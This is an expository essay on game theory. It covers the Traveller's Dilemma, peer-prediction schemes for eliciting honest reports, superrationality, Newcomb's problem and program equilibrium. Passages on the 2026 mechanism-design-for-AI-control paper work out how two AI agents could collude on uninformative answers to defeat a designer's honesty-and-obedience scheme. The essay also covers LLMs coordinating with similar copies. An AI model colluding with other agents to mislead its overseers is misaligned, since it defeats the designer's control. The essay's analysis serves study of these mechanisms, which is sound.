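An airline loses two passengers' suitcases, which contain identical antiques. The manager does not know what the antiques were worth, so he separates the passengers and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from $2 to $100. If the claims match, both passengers receive that amount. If they differ, the manager treats the lower claim as the true value. The passenger who made the lower claim receives that amount plus a $2 bonus, and the other receives that amount minus a $2 penalty.

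This rule may discourage exaggeration, but it also rewards a passenger for claiming slightly less than the other. Suppose the antiques were worth $60 and both passengers know it. If both claim $60, each receives $60. If A claims $59 instead, A receives $61. B can work this out and claim $58, which makes $57 the best claim for A, and so on down to $2. The undercutting stops there because $2 is the lowest permitted claim and a passenger who asked for more would receive nothing. Both claiming $2 is the only Nash equilibrium, whatever the antiques were worth. The manager therefore gets two separate, matching claims and learns nothing about the luggage from them.

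A few of A's possible payments show how this differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B claims $100 | B claims $99 | B claims $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A claims $100** | $100 | $97 | $0 |
| **A claims $99** | $101 | $99 | $0 |
| **A claims $2** | $4 | $4 | $2 |

Claiming $2 is not a dominant strategy, since A does far better by claiming $99 than $2 if B claims $100. The argument for $2 depends on a long chain of reasoning about what each passenger expects of the other. If the manager allowed only claims of $2 and $3, the argument would take one step and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

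In experiments, most people do not follow the chain of reasoning to its end. When the bonus and penalty are small, they usually make claims close to the maximum and earn much more than they would at the equilibrium. Capra, Goeree and colleagues found in 1999 that the equilibrium predicts behaviour fairly well when the bonus and penalty are large, but badly when they are small. Morone and colleagues found in 2014 that groups deciding together make lower claims than individuals and respond more to the size of the bonus.

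A larger bonus and penalty make it riskier for A to trust B. Suppose A thinks B will claim either $100 or $2, and is choosing between $99 and $2. With a $2 bonus and penalty, $99 is the better choice if the chance that B claims $100 is above about 2 per cent. With a $50 bonus and penalty, the chance has to be above 34 per cent.

Small bonuses lead to claims near the maximum and large ones to claims near the minimum, so the manager learns little about what the luggage was worth. Real passengers might still be more honest, because some people dislike lying. Laboratory versions of the game usually can't show how many people would report honestly, because they involve no luggage and the players have no true value to report.

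The manager could stop the undercutting by making the bonus and penalty less than $1. A passenger who claimed a dollar less than the other would then give up more than the bonus added. But every matching pair of claims from $2 to $100 would be an equilibrium. The passengers might settle on $60 because both know it is the true value. They could just as easily settle on $100, which is also an obvious choice and pays each of them $40 more.

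## Paying each party by how its answer compares with the others'

The airline manager could compare the passengers' claims but could not reward the true one. People who run surveys, review sites and paid labelling work have the same difficulty. If two people observed the same thing, what one saw is evidence about what the other saw, so their honest answers tend to be related. One way around the difficulty is therefore to pay each party according to how well its answer predicts or fits the others'. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, named this method peer prediction.

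The simplest version pays the parties if their answers match. Suppose two witnesses, A and B, each saw a lorry just before an accident, and the questioner wants to know whether its headlights were on. Beforehand, "on" and "off" are equally likely. Each witness is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The questioner separates them and pays each $1 if they give the same answer.

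If both are honest, their answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A therefore expects 68 cents for reporting what A saw and 32 cents for reporting the opposite. The scheme is incentive compatible because each party does best by being honest when the other is honest.

But if B is going to say yes whatever happened, A should say yes too. Their answers then match every time, each earns a full dollar, and the questioner learns nothing about the headlights. Always saying yes is therefore an uninformative equilibrium, as is always saying no. The witnesses could also agree to report the opposite of what they saw. They would match 68 per cent of the time, as honest witnesses do, and a questioner who did not know about the agreement could not tell the difference.

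The witnesses are therefore in a coordination game, and its honest equilibrium pays less than two of the dishonest ones.

### True answers that are unlikely to match

When one answer is much more common than the other, honesty may not be an equilibrium. Miller and colleagues give an example of a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives 85 per cent of its users a good experience, and a low-quality one 45 per cent. Someone who has had a bad experience should suspect low quality, but the next user still has a 54 per cent chance of a good experience. If the questioner pays for a match, this person should report a good experience.

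In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove that paying for agreement can elicit common knowledge, which means what everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. One of their examples is the ESP Game, which has produced labels for more than a hundred million images. Two players see the same picture and score points when both type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player might not know what a woodcock is.

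Common knowledge can be much less than what everyone knows. Another of their examples amounts to a game with three cards, one of which is on a table. Card 1 shows a star and has a 40 per cent chance of being the card on the table. Cards 2 and 3 show triangles and have chances of 35 and 25 per cent. A can tell card 1 from the other two, and B can tell card 3 from the other two. Each must name the more likely shape, and they earn a reward if they agree.

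1. If B is honest, B says "triangle" on seeing card 3 and "star" otherwise, because card 1 is slightly more likely than card 2.
2. When A knows that the card shows a triangle, there is a 58 per cent chance that it is card 2 and B will say "star". A should therefore say "star" as well.
3. B can work out that A will say "star" every time, so B should do the same.

If card 3 is on the table, both players are certain that it shows a triangle, and both say "star".

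Two witnesses who have heard the same rumour about the lorry can match every time by repeating it, but would match only 68 per cent of the time if each reported their own observations. A questioner who pays them for agreement may therefore hear the rumour instead of what they saw.

### Treating an answer as a prediction

Miller and colleagues avoid the bias towards common answers by paying for predictions instead of matches. Their method requires a common prior, which means that the parties and the questioner start with the same beliefs about how likely each fact is and what people tend to observe when it is true. It then works as follows:

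1. A reports what A observed.
2. The questioner calculates what a person with that observation should expect B to report.
3. B makes a report, and the questioner scores the prediction against it.

The score comes from a scoring rule, a formula for rewarding forecasts. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect the highest score only when they state the probabilities they believe. The quadratic rule, for example, gives twice the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities.

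In the product example, a good experience implies a 71 per cent chance that the next person will also have a good one, and a bad experience implies a 54 per cent chance. The quadratic rule then gives A these scores:

| | B reports a good experience | B reports a bad experience |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports a good experience** | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| **A reports a bad experience** | 0.57 | 0.43 |

If B is honest, A expects 0.50 for truthfully reporting a bad experience and 0.44 for claiming it was good. After a good experience, A expects 0.59 for reporting it truthfully and 0.53 for claiming it was bad. A does not have to calculate these values, but must trust the questioner to calculate them correctly and B to be honest.

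The differences are small, so the questioner may have to pay a lot for each point. Someone who never tries the product can expect 0.54 points by always reporting a good experience, while someone who tries it and answers honestly can expect 0.56. If trying the product takes a dollar's worth of effort, a point must be worth at least $46 to justify the effort. Miller and colleagues suggest raising the payments in the same way to outweigh a conflict of interest, such as a reviewer's friendship with a restaurant's owner.

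They also consider reviewers who answer in turn, with each scored against the next. The last reviewer has nobody to be scored against and so no reason to be honest. That removes the incentive for the one before, and so on back to the start. They solve this by collecting the last few answers in secret and scoring them against each other in a ring.

The common prior is harder to arrange. Under the quadratic rule, A's best answer is the one whose prediction is closer to what A believes about B. The predicted chance that B reports a good experience is 54 per cent if A reports a bad one and 71 per cent if A reports a good one, so A should report a bad experience only if A thinks the chance is below 62 per cent. Suppose A had a bad experience but has heard from several friends that they liked the product, and now puts the chance at 65 per cent. A expects to be paid more for lying, because the questioner's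 calculation doesn't account for what the friends said. Miller and colleagues would let people report such beliefs separately, preferably before they try the product.

Scoring predictions also leaves the uninformative equilibria in place. If both parties always report a good experience, each scores 0.83, far above the average of 0.56 for honest reporting. Always reporting a bad experience is also an equilibrium, but each party then scores only 0.43.

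### Answers that are more common than people expect

A questioner often does not know what the parties believed beforehand. In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to manage without this information, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The score for giving answer *k* is

log(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ),

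where *x*ₖ is the fraction of respondents who gave that answer and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the fractions they predicted. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 per cent of respondents say yes to a question when everyone predicted 20 per cent. Each yes scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and each no scores log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It is the sum of *x*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*x*ₖ) over all the answers, where *p*ₖ is the respondent's prediction of *x*ₖ. The sum is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

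The method relies on people thinking their own opinion or experience is more common than others think it is. Suppose a large crowd saw the lorry. A witness who saw its headlights on expects 68 per cent of the crowd to say yes, but knows that people who saw them off will predict only 32 per cent, so yes is likely to be more common than the crowd as a whole predicts. If the others are honest, this witness expects a score of 0.13 for saying yes and −0.43 for saying no.

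Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out two weaknesses. The proof needs an unlimited, or at least very large, number of respondents, though later versions work with small groups. No other equilibrium gives a higher score for answers than honesty does, but some may give the same score. If the two parts of the score have equal weight, respondents' scores always sum to zero, so every equilibrium pays the same on average.

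### An example where colluders could betray each other

Economists knew how to exploit related information well before anyone applied it to reviews. In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean studied auctions in which each bidder's private valuation is evidence about the others'. They showed that the seller can combine the auction with bets on what the other bidders will say, with terms set so that each bidder does best by being honest. In theory, the seller can then collect everything the bidders were willing to pay.

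In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply this idea to AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer does not know. Their simplest example has two agents. Each is either a high type or a low type and knows only its own type. Half the time, both are high. Otherwise one is high and the other is low, and each agent is equally likely to be the low one. The designer wants both agents to take a certain action when both are high, and neither to take it otherwise, but each agent always wants to take it.

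A high type therefore thinks the other agent is high with probability 2/3, while a low type is certain of it. Each agent reports its type, and the quadratic rule scores the belief that goes with the report. If the other agent is honest, the expected scores are these:

| | Reports "high" | Reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **High type** | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| **Low type** | 7/9 | 1 |

Either type loses 2/9 by lying. The designer adds a payment that cancels the agents' preference for the action, and imposes an unlimited penalty on any agent that disobeys instructions. Honesty and obedience are then an equilibrium, and the designer always gets the right result.

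More generally, Bergemann and colleagues prove that if each type has different beliefs about the others, large enough scores let the designer get any behaviour the agents are capable of. With beliefs as far apart as these, the designer would have to multiply the scores by at least 45 if an agent could gain up to 10 by lying. They think such large rewards may be realistic for AI systems, since raising a reward in training need not cost money. But the designer also has to know exactly what each type believes about the others.

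The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but does not rule out others. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the same scores to find out what happens if both agents ignore their types:

| | B always reports "high" | B always reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **A always reports "high"** | A: 7/9, B: 7/9 | A: 1/9, B: 1 |
| **A always reports "low"** | A: 1, B: 1/9 | A: −1, B: −1 |

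Two honest agents score 2/3 each on average, because three-quarters of agents are high types expecting 5/9 and the rest are low types expecting 1. If both always report "high", each scores 7/9, so both would gain by agreeing to do it. But as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each is then tempted to break the agreement, because switching to "low" would raise its own score to 1.

It is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma, because "low" is not dominant. If B switches to "low", A scores 1/9 by staying with "high" and −1 by switching too. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. It has an equilibrium in which one agent always says "high" and the other always says "low".

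Breaking the collusion therefore does not guarantee truthful answers. If both agents always say "high", the designer tells them to take the action every time, and if one of them switches to "low", the designer tells them never to take it. Either instruction is right half the time. In another equilibrium, each agent ignores its type and says "low" at random one time in six, which gives the same average payoff as honest reporting, 2/3.

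### Why uninformative equilibria are hard to avoid

*Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) proves that any scheme has an uninformative equilibrium if it offers a finite list of possible answers and pays only according to what the parties say. If the others ignore what they saw, their answers don't depend on the facts, so what A saw doesn't help A predict those answers. A may as well ignore it too. The parties are then playing an ordinary game in which everyone picks an answer from a list. Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium, although the parties may have to choose at random.

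They also prove that no scheme can give every party a definite reason to be honest unless the questioner assumes something about what the parties know. Suppose only A can tell a forged painting from a genuine one. The other parties will give the same answers about both paintings, so comparing A's answer with theirs cannot reward A for getting it right. This is a serious limitation because a questioner may well want to know something only one party has noticed.

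Paying everyone a fixed amount gives nobody a reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium whatever the parties know, but so is ignoring the facts.

Waggoner and Chen mention several partial solutions. The questioner can try to make honesty the focal answer, check a small share of the answers, or include some trusted parties who always answer honestly. The ESP Game pairs its players at random so that they can coordinate only on the picture.

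A few trusted parties can be enough if matching their answers pays much more. Suppose A knows that B will always say yes about the lorry, but one time in ten the questioner secretly compares A's answer with that of a trusted witness instead of B's. The trusted witness is right 80 per cent of the time. If A saw the headlights off and every match pays $1, A still earns more on average by saying yes. Answering honestly earns A more only if a match with the trusted witness pays more than $25 while a match with B still pays $1.

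### Making the truth pay best

A questioner who cannot remove the uninformative equilibria may be able to make them less profitable. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) found that when the question is yes-or-no and the questioner knows the common prior, peer prediction has between seven and nine equilibria, including honesty, the two constant answers and several with some random lying. In their solution, the questioner first chooses a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium except the constant answers, then fines each party whenever all of the *others* give the same answer.

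A's own answer does not affect whether A pays the fine, so the fine does not change which answer is best for A. But it makes unanimity expensive. Suppose eleven people witnessed the lorry, the questioner pays each $1 for matching another randomly chosen witness, and the fine is also $1. If everyone is honest, the ten others all agree about 11 per cent of the time, so each witness expects to earn 68 cents and pay 11 cents in fines, for a net 57 cents. If everyone always says yes, each earns $1 and pays a $1 fine, for a net of zero.

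This cannot work with two parties, because each party has only one other to be compared with, and a single answer cannot show disagreement. A questioner may need many more, because honest parties in a small group will often all give the same answer. In one fairly unfavourable example, Kong and colleagues found that 30 parties were enough.

The witnesses could still get around the fine if they could share their earnings. Ten could always say yes and the eleventh could always say no. Each of the ten would expect 90 cents and pay no fine, since the other witnesses' answers would always include a no. The eleventh would lose a dollar, leaving the group $8 to share, or 73 cents each, compared with 57 cents each for honesty. Without a payment from the others, the eleventh would rather say yes.

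The fine also does not deter witnesses who all report the opposite of what they saw. Kong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that one answer is more common than the other, so that a questioner who knows the prior can recognise the reversal. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a questioner who does not know the prior cannot always make honesty pay more than agreeing to swap the answers. They designed a payment scheme in which swapping pays the same as honesty, and any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays less. The scheme rewards individuals for agreeing but reduces everyone's pay if there is too little disagreement overall. They consider swapping unnatural and risky because everyone would have to agree on the same swap.

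Questioners with many similar questions can use a simpler method, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013. The questioner pays A and B for agreeing on the same question and subtracts an amount based on how often their answers to *different* questions agree. Suppose the witnesses saw many lorries, half of them with headlights on. Honest answers match 68 per cent of the time for the same lorry and 50 per cent for different lorries, so honesty earns an average of 18 cents. Always saying yes earns nothing, because the answers match just as often on different lorries as on the same one.

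The parties can still coordinate on something other than the truth if it varies from question to question. They might say yes whenever the lorry's number plate ends in an even digit. Their answers would then always match on the same lorry and match half the time on different ones, so they would earn 50 cents. This works only if both parties can see the number plate or the questioner mentions it.

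Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, pursue the more ambitious aim of making honesty a dominant strategy. They treat another party's answer as an unreliable measurement of the truth and correct for its errors. If B is right 80 per cent of the time, the questioner could pay A $1.33 for matching B and charge A 33 cents for disagreeing. A then expects $1 for a true answer and nothing for a false one, as if the questioner could check the facts.

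But to make the correction, the questioner has to use the parties' answers to many questions to estimate how often B is wrong. If the others always say yes, their answers contain no information about the facts for a correction to recover. Honesty would then not raise A's payment, though it might not lower it either.

### What people do under these payments

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled experiment on whether people play the honest equilibrium. Nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, played a game about children collecting sweets at Halloween. One type of house gave out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other type 70 per cent, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. In each round, every player in a group of three or four secretly received a sweet from the same house, then told a clown which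 kind it was. The clown paid them according to how their claims compared.

The researchers tried four payment rules. Under the first two, a constant answer paid more than honesty. Under the third, it was not an equilibrium for all four players to give the same constant answer, but it was an equilibrium for three to always give one answer and the fourth to always give the other. Under the last, constant answers paid much less than honesty.

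| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all always give the same answer | Games that ended in an equilibrium of constant answers | Games that ended with all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% on M&M's, few on gummy bears | About 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% | None |
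| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the second rule both constant answers paid the same, which the researchers had hoped would make it hard to agree on one. But gummy bears were slightly more common, and players said afterwards that they had chosen them for that reason. The last two rules prevented most groups from settling on constant answers but did not make people honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players seemed to answer almost at random.

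In a fifth version, players earned 90 cents a round whatever they said. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 15 to 20 per cent under the first, third and fourth rules. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than lying, because it prompts people to look for a strategy.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to peer prediction. Players on the flat rate played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, whereas the others played 20 or 30 rounds with the same people and saw a summary of each round's claims, conditions nearly ideal for learning to coordinate. The instructions also presented false claims as perfectly acceptable. Kong and colleagues add that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, and that a real surveyor would encourage people to tell the truth. Peer prediction may be more useful when finding the answer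 takes work, since a flat rate gives people no reason to do that work.

An earlier trial of the Bayesian truth serum was more encouraging. According to Gao and colleagues, Leslie John and others asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had used questionable research practices, and those rewarded for honesty under the serum admitted to more of them. Few people would falsely admit to such practices, so the extra admissions were probably true, although the researchers could not check.

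### Parties that learn, and observations that are not yes or no

Some players in Gao and colleagues' experiment seem to have learned as they played. Under the first rule, about a third claimed M&M's throughout, but another third began with other answers and switched to M&M's during the game. Shi Feng, Fang-Yi Yu and Yiling Chen studied this kind of learning mathematically in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022). They first considered parties that learn well, in the sense that each eventually earns about as much as the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight, and found that such parties may still not become honest.

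They then considered parties whose choices depend only on the total that each strategy would have earned so far. Under a payment scheme like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, which compares answers to the same question and to different questions, these parties do converge on honesty. This need not conflict with the Halloween experiment, where constant answers earned more than honesty under the first two rules, so players who learned from their earnings had good reason to adopt them. In the many-question scheme, constant answers earn nothing on average.

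Most of this theory also assumes that a party observes one of a few distinct things, such as headlights that are on or off. But people often have an impression that could fall anywhere on a scale, and must decide where "good" begins. Miller and colleagues prove that if there are only two types of product, a questioner can choose the categories and payments so that reporting the right category is an equilibrium. They leave open whether this is possible in more complicated cases.

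Paying parties for matching answers can lead almost all of them to give the same answer, whatever they observed. Suppose guests' impressions of hotels average 50 points, and a guest whose impression is above average should expect another guest's impression of the same hotel to be half as far above it. If the others say "good" from 60 points upwards, a guest with an impression of 65 expects another guest's to be about 57.5, and so should say "bad". Only guests above 70 should say "good". But if everyone adopts that cutoff, the best cutoff becomes 90, and soon almost nobody says "good" about any hotel. A cutoff of exactly 50 is an equilibrium, but if it moves slightly in either direction, it keeps drifting further that way.

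Rafael Frongillo, Ian Kash and Mary Monroe analysed this problem for several well-known schemes in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025). They found that when people's impressions lie on a continuous scale, only certain cutoffs between the two answers are equilibria, even under schemes that make honesty an equilibrium when there are only two possible observations. Some of those equilibria are unstable, so parties who start close to one may move away from it as they adjust to each other. People asked whether a hotel is good may therefore apply a different standard from the one the questioner intended, even if nobody set out to collude.

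## Parties that reason alike or can predict one another

Separate rooms stop A and B from influencing each other, but they don't make their choices independent. Two students who do the same sum in different rooms will usually write down the same answer, although neither influences the other. If suspects who reason alike also tend to choose alike, the usual argument for confessing may fail, because it holds B's choice fixed.

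### Superrationality

Anatol Rapoport argued for silence in this way in 1966, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the argument famous in a *Scientific American* column in 1983. Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) starts from the idea that a valid argument should convince every rational person. If reason alone settles what to do in a symmetrical dilemma, all rational parties will reach the same conclusion. Either all of them will stay silent or all of them will confess, and each prefers that all stay silent. Hofstadter called parties superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do the same.

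He tried the idea on twenty friends, who each chose a single move to play against all nineteen others. If two friends both made the move that corresponds to silence, each earned $3. If both confessed, each earned $1. If only one confessed, that player earned $5 and the other earned nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if everyone had chosen silence, and $19 if everyone had confessed. Six friends chose silence and earned $15 each, while the fourteen who confessed earned $43 each.

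Hofstadter complained that some of the six had made the right choice for the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. One of the confessors, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to stay silent about a third of the time and guessed, nearly correctly, that about a third of the others would do so. He then worked out that he would earn about three times as much by confessing. He had used his own mind as a model of the others' but still treated their choices as fixed when he made his own.

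Similarity between suspects can also make them less likely to stay silent. In a game that Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented, twenty people each sit alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. This is a coordination game, and refraining is worthwhile only if each of the other nineteen is less than about 11 per cent likely to push. People who notice themselves hesitating slightly have reason to think that the others are hesitating too, which is a reason to hesitate more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". The same kind of doubt could lead suspects who have promised each other silence to talk.

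### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers had been arguing about a similar puzzle, Newcomb's problem, since Robert Nozick discussed it in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

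People who take only the opaque box almost always get the million, which seems a good reason to take only that box. But its contents are already settled, so anyone who takes both boxes gets a thousand dollars more than they would have got by taking the opaque box alone.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, which corresponds to confessing, and each receives $1 million if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. A's position is then as follows:

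1. A can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. A may also receive a million, but nothing A does now can affect that.
3. A receives the million only if B leaves B's thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two features, but in place of the third, A receives the million only if the predictor expected A to leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction does not have to come before A chooses, provided that A cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, so long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to predict A's choice. The best such process would be to put a replica of A "in a replica of my predicament" and see what the replica does. B is in the same predicament and so is a rough replica of A.

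B can be a very rough replica of A. With a thousand and a million dollars at stake, the two lines of reasoning conflict when A thinks B is more than 50.05 per cent likely to match A's choice. Below that figure, both lead to taking the thousand. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. Sobel and Lewis may disagree partly about labels, since Lewis accepts that the conflict disappears when A and B are too unlike.

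### What each theory tells a suspect to do

A general theory supports each line of reasoning. Under evidential decision theory, people ought to judge an act by the results they should expect on learning that they had chosen it. Under causal decision theory, they ought to judge it by the results it would cause, holding fixed whatever it cannot affect.

In the standard matrix, let *q* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whether A stays silent or confesses. If A is an evidential reasoner, A expects *q* + 10(1 − *q*) years in prison for staying silent and 5*q* for confessing. Silence is better when 10 − 9*q* < 5*q*, or when *q* is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent).

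| Probability that B matches A's choice | Years A expects after staying silent | Years A expects after confessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 5/7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 5 |

A causal reasoner instead starts with a probability *p* that B will stay silent, and uses the same *p* for both of A's options. Confessing then saves 5 − 4*p* years, which is always at least one. The causal reasoner therefore confesses at any *q*, even if A is certain that B will choose as A does.

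A high rate of matching is not enough to make an evidential reasoner stay silent. Suppose 95 per cent of suspects confess, for reasons that have nothing to do with their partners. Two suspects will then match about 90 per cent of the time, nearly always because both confess. But if A stays silent, B is still 95 per cent likely to confess, so A should confess too.

It is therefore safer to use two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that B stays silent if A does, and *q*₂ the chance that B confesses if A does. The evidential reasoner stays silent when

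9*q*₁ + 5*q*₂ > 10.

In the example, *q*₁ is 0.05 and *q*₂ is 0.95, which gives only 5.2. Similarly, each of Hofstadter's friends who chose silence matched only 5 of the other 19 players, so an evidential reasoner who had known this would have confessed.

The condition also shows that A's best choice depends on what B will do if B's reasoning does not follow A's. If B will confess in that case, *q*₂ is 1 and A should stay silent when *q*₁ is above 5/9. If B will stay silent in that case, *q*₁ is 1 and A should stay silent when *q*₂ is above just 1/5.

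In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) build an equilibrium concept on this idea. Each party asks what would happen if it switched from the expected choice and the other party made the same switch with a given probability. A probability of zero gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, while at one the parties are exact copies, who must choose whatever is best for both. With the standard sentences, mutual silence and mutual confession are both equilibria if the probability is between 1/5 and 5/9, so partial similarity can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game.

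### The argument for silence, premise by premise

The evidential case, as A might put it, has four steps:

1. B is in the same position as I am and reasons as I do.
2. B will therefore probably make whatever choice I make.
3. So I can expect about one year if I stay silent and about five if I confess.
4. I should make the choice after which I can expect the shorter sentence.

A causal theorist can object to the first premise because real suspects differ in nerve, experience and much else. But B only has to be similar enough for *q* to exceed 5/7, and the similarity doesn't have to be in rationality. Lewis points out that two people may be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality. This answers the objection in principle, but 5/7 is about 71 per cent, which is a high threshold for two people in a situation that neither may have faced before.

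A more serious objection to the second premise is that if only one answer is rational, it may be to confess, because confession is dominant. Schmidt-Petri observes that because the game is symmetric, it is unsurprising that two players who want the best payoff act alike. But if they act alike because both see that confession is dominant, A has no reason to expect the other player to stay silent if A does.

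Hofstadter would answer that A cannot assume the conclusion while still working it out. A girl dividing 507 by 13 can be sure, before she finishes, that a boy doing the same division across the country will get the same answer, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. The analogy is weaker than it looks because A is supposed to choose silence based on a preference that both suspects stay silent, while the girl's preference that both children write 49 would not make it the right answer.

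The causal theorist objects that the third premise leaves out the two outcomes in which the suspects choose differently. If B's decision is already in a sealed envelope, A would serve less time by confessing, whatever B decided. Hofstadter replies that A's choice should change what A believes is in the envelope, even though it does not change what is there. If sound reasoning leads A to confess, it has probably led B to confess as well.

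Leslie (1991) goes further in the case of an exact double. If one person throws a stone, the double must throw one too, and Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the second throw. He says it isn't true causation but is just as good for guaranteeing that something gets done. His argument is much more persuasive for a perfect double than for a partner in crime, who only resembles A and could easily do something else.

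The two theories disagree mainly about the fourth premise. Causal theorists think the evidential reasoner mistakes a sign of a good result for a way of causing it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer gave the example of a Calvinist who avoids sin in order to have been saved, even though he believes God has already decided whether he is saved.

Evidential theorists can point out that people who leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem usually become millionaires, and that two evidential reasoners who know they are alike serve one year each, while two causal reasoners serve five each. Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that people who take both boxes never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it, because whether it was there had already been settled.

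A questioner needs to know how the parties reason, but doesn't have to decide who is right. Most of Hofstadter's friends reasoned causally, or at least chose as if they did. Most of the AI models that Kundu and colleagues tested stayed silent more often as their reported similarity rose.

### Programs that read each other

Parties can also coordinate in a way that a causal theorist would accept. If B can inspect A's method of deciding before B chooses, that method affects what B does.

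Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which computer programs play the game once against each opponent. Each program receives the other's full text before choosing. It could try to predict the opponent's choice by running the opponent's program. But if the opponent does the same, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

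Howard's solution, MIRROR, stays silent if the two programs' texts are identical and confesses if they are not. In his example, mutual silence is worth 2 points to each program and mutual confession is worth 1. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always confess all play one another, each MIRROR scores 13 and each of the others scores 9.

Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the parties choose programs instead of moves. With the standard sentences, two suspects represented by MIRROR serve one year each. If B submits a different program, A's program confesses and B serves at least five years, so B cannot gain by switching.

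Always confessing is also a program equilibrium, so the parties still have to coordinate. Tennenholtz proves that many other results are possible, including unfair ones. For example, the parties could use programs under which A always stays silent and B confesses four times in nine, with both confessing if either party changes its program. A would then expect a sentence of five years, no worse than under mutual confession, and B less than seven months.

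Comparing texts is fragile. As Howard notes, a few extra spaces in one program would make two versions of MIRROR confess against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, get around this with a program called FairBot, which looks at what the other program does instead of how its text is written:

1. Read the other party's program.
2. Search for a mathematical proof that it stays silent against this one.
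3. If there is a proof, stay silent.
4. If there is no proof, confess.

Suppose A uses FairBot and B's program always confesses. A sound proof system cannot prove something false, so the search in line 2 fails and A confesses in line 4. If B's program always stays silent, the search succeeds easily and A stays silent in line 3. FairBot therefore never leaves A silent while B confesses.

If B uses FairBot too, line 2 looks circular. A's program will stay silent only if it can prove that B's will, and B's only if it can prove that A's will. A theorem in logic, which Martin Löb published in 1955, breaks the circle. It says that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs stay silent:

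1. Suppose there is a proof of X.
2. A's search would then find a proof that B's program stays silent, so line 3 would make A's program stay silent.
3. For the same reason, B's program would stay silent, so X would be true.
4. The proof system can go through these steps itself, using the text of the two programs. It can therefore prove that if there is a proof of X, then X is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of X.

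Both searches succeed, so both programs stay silent. This works even if the two versions of FairBot are in different programming languages.

The default in line 4 is essential. A more trusting program would stay silent unless it could prove that the other will confess. If two such programs meet, the same argument with the moves exchanged shows that both will confess. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the trusting program meets a version of FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, the trusting program stays silent and the other confesses. In the standard matrix, the trusting party then gets ten years.

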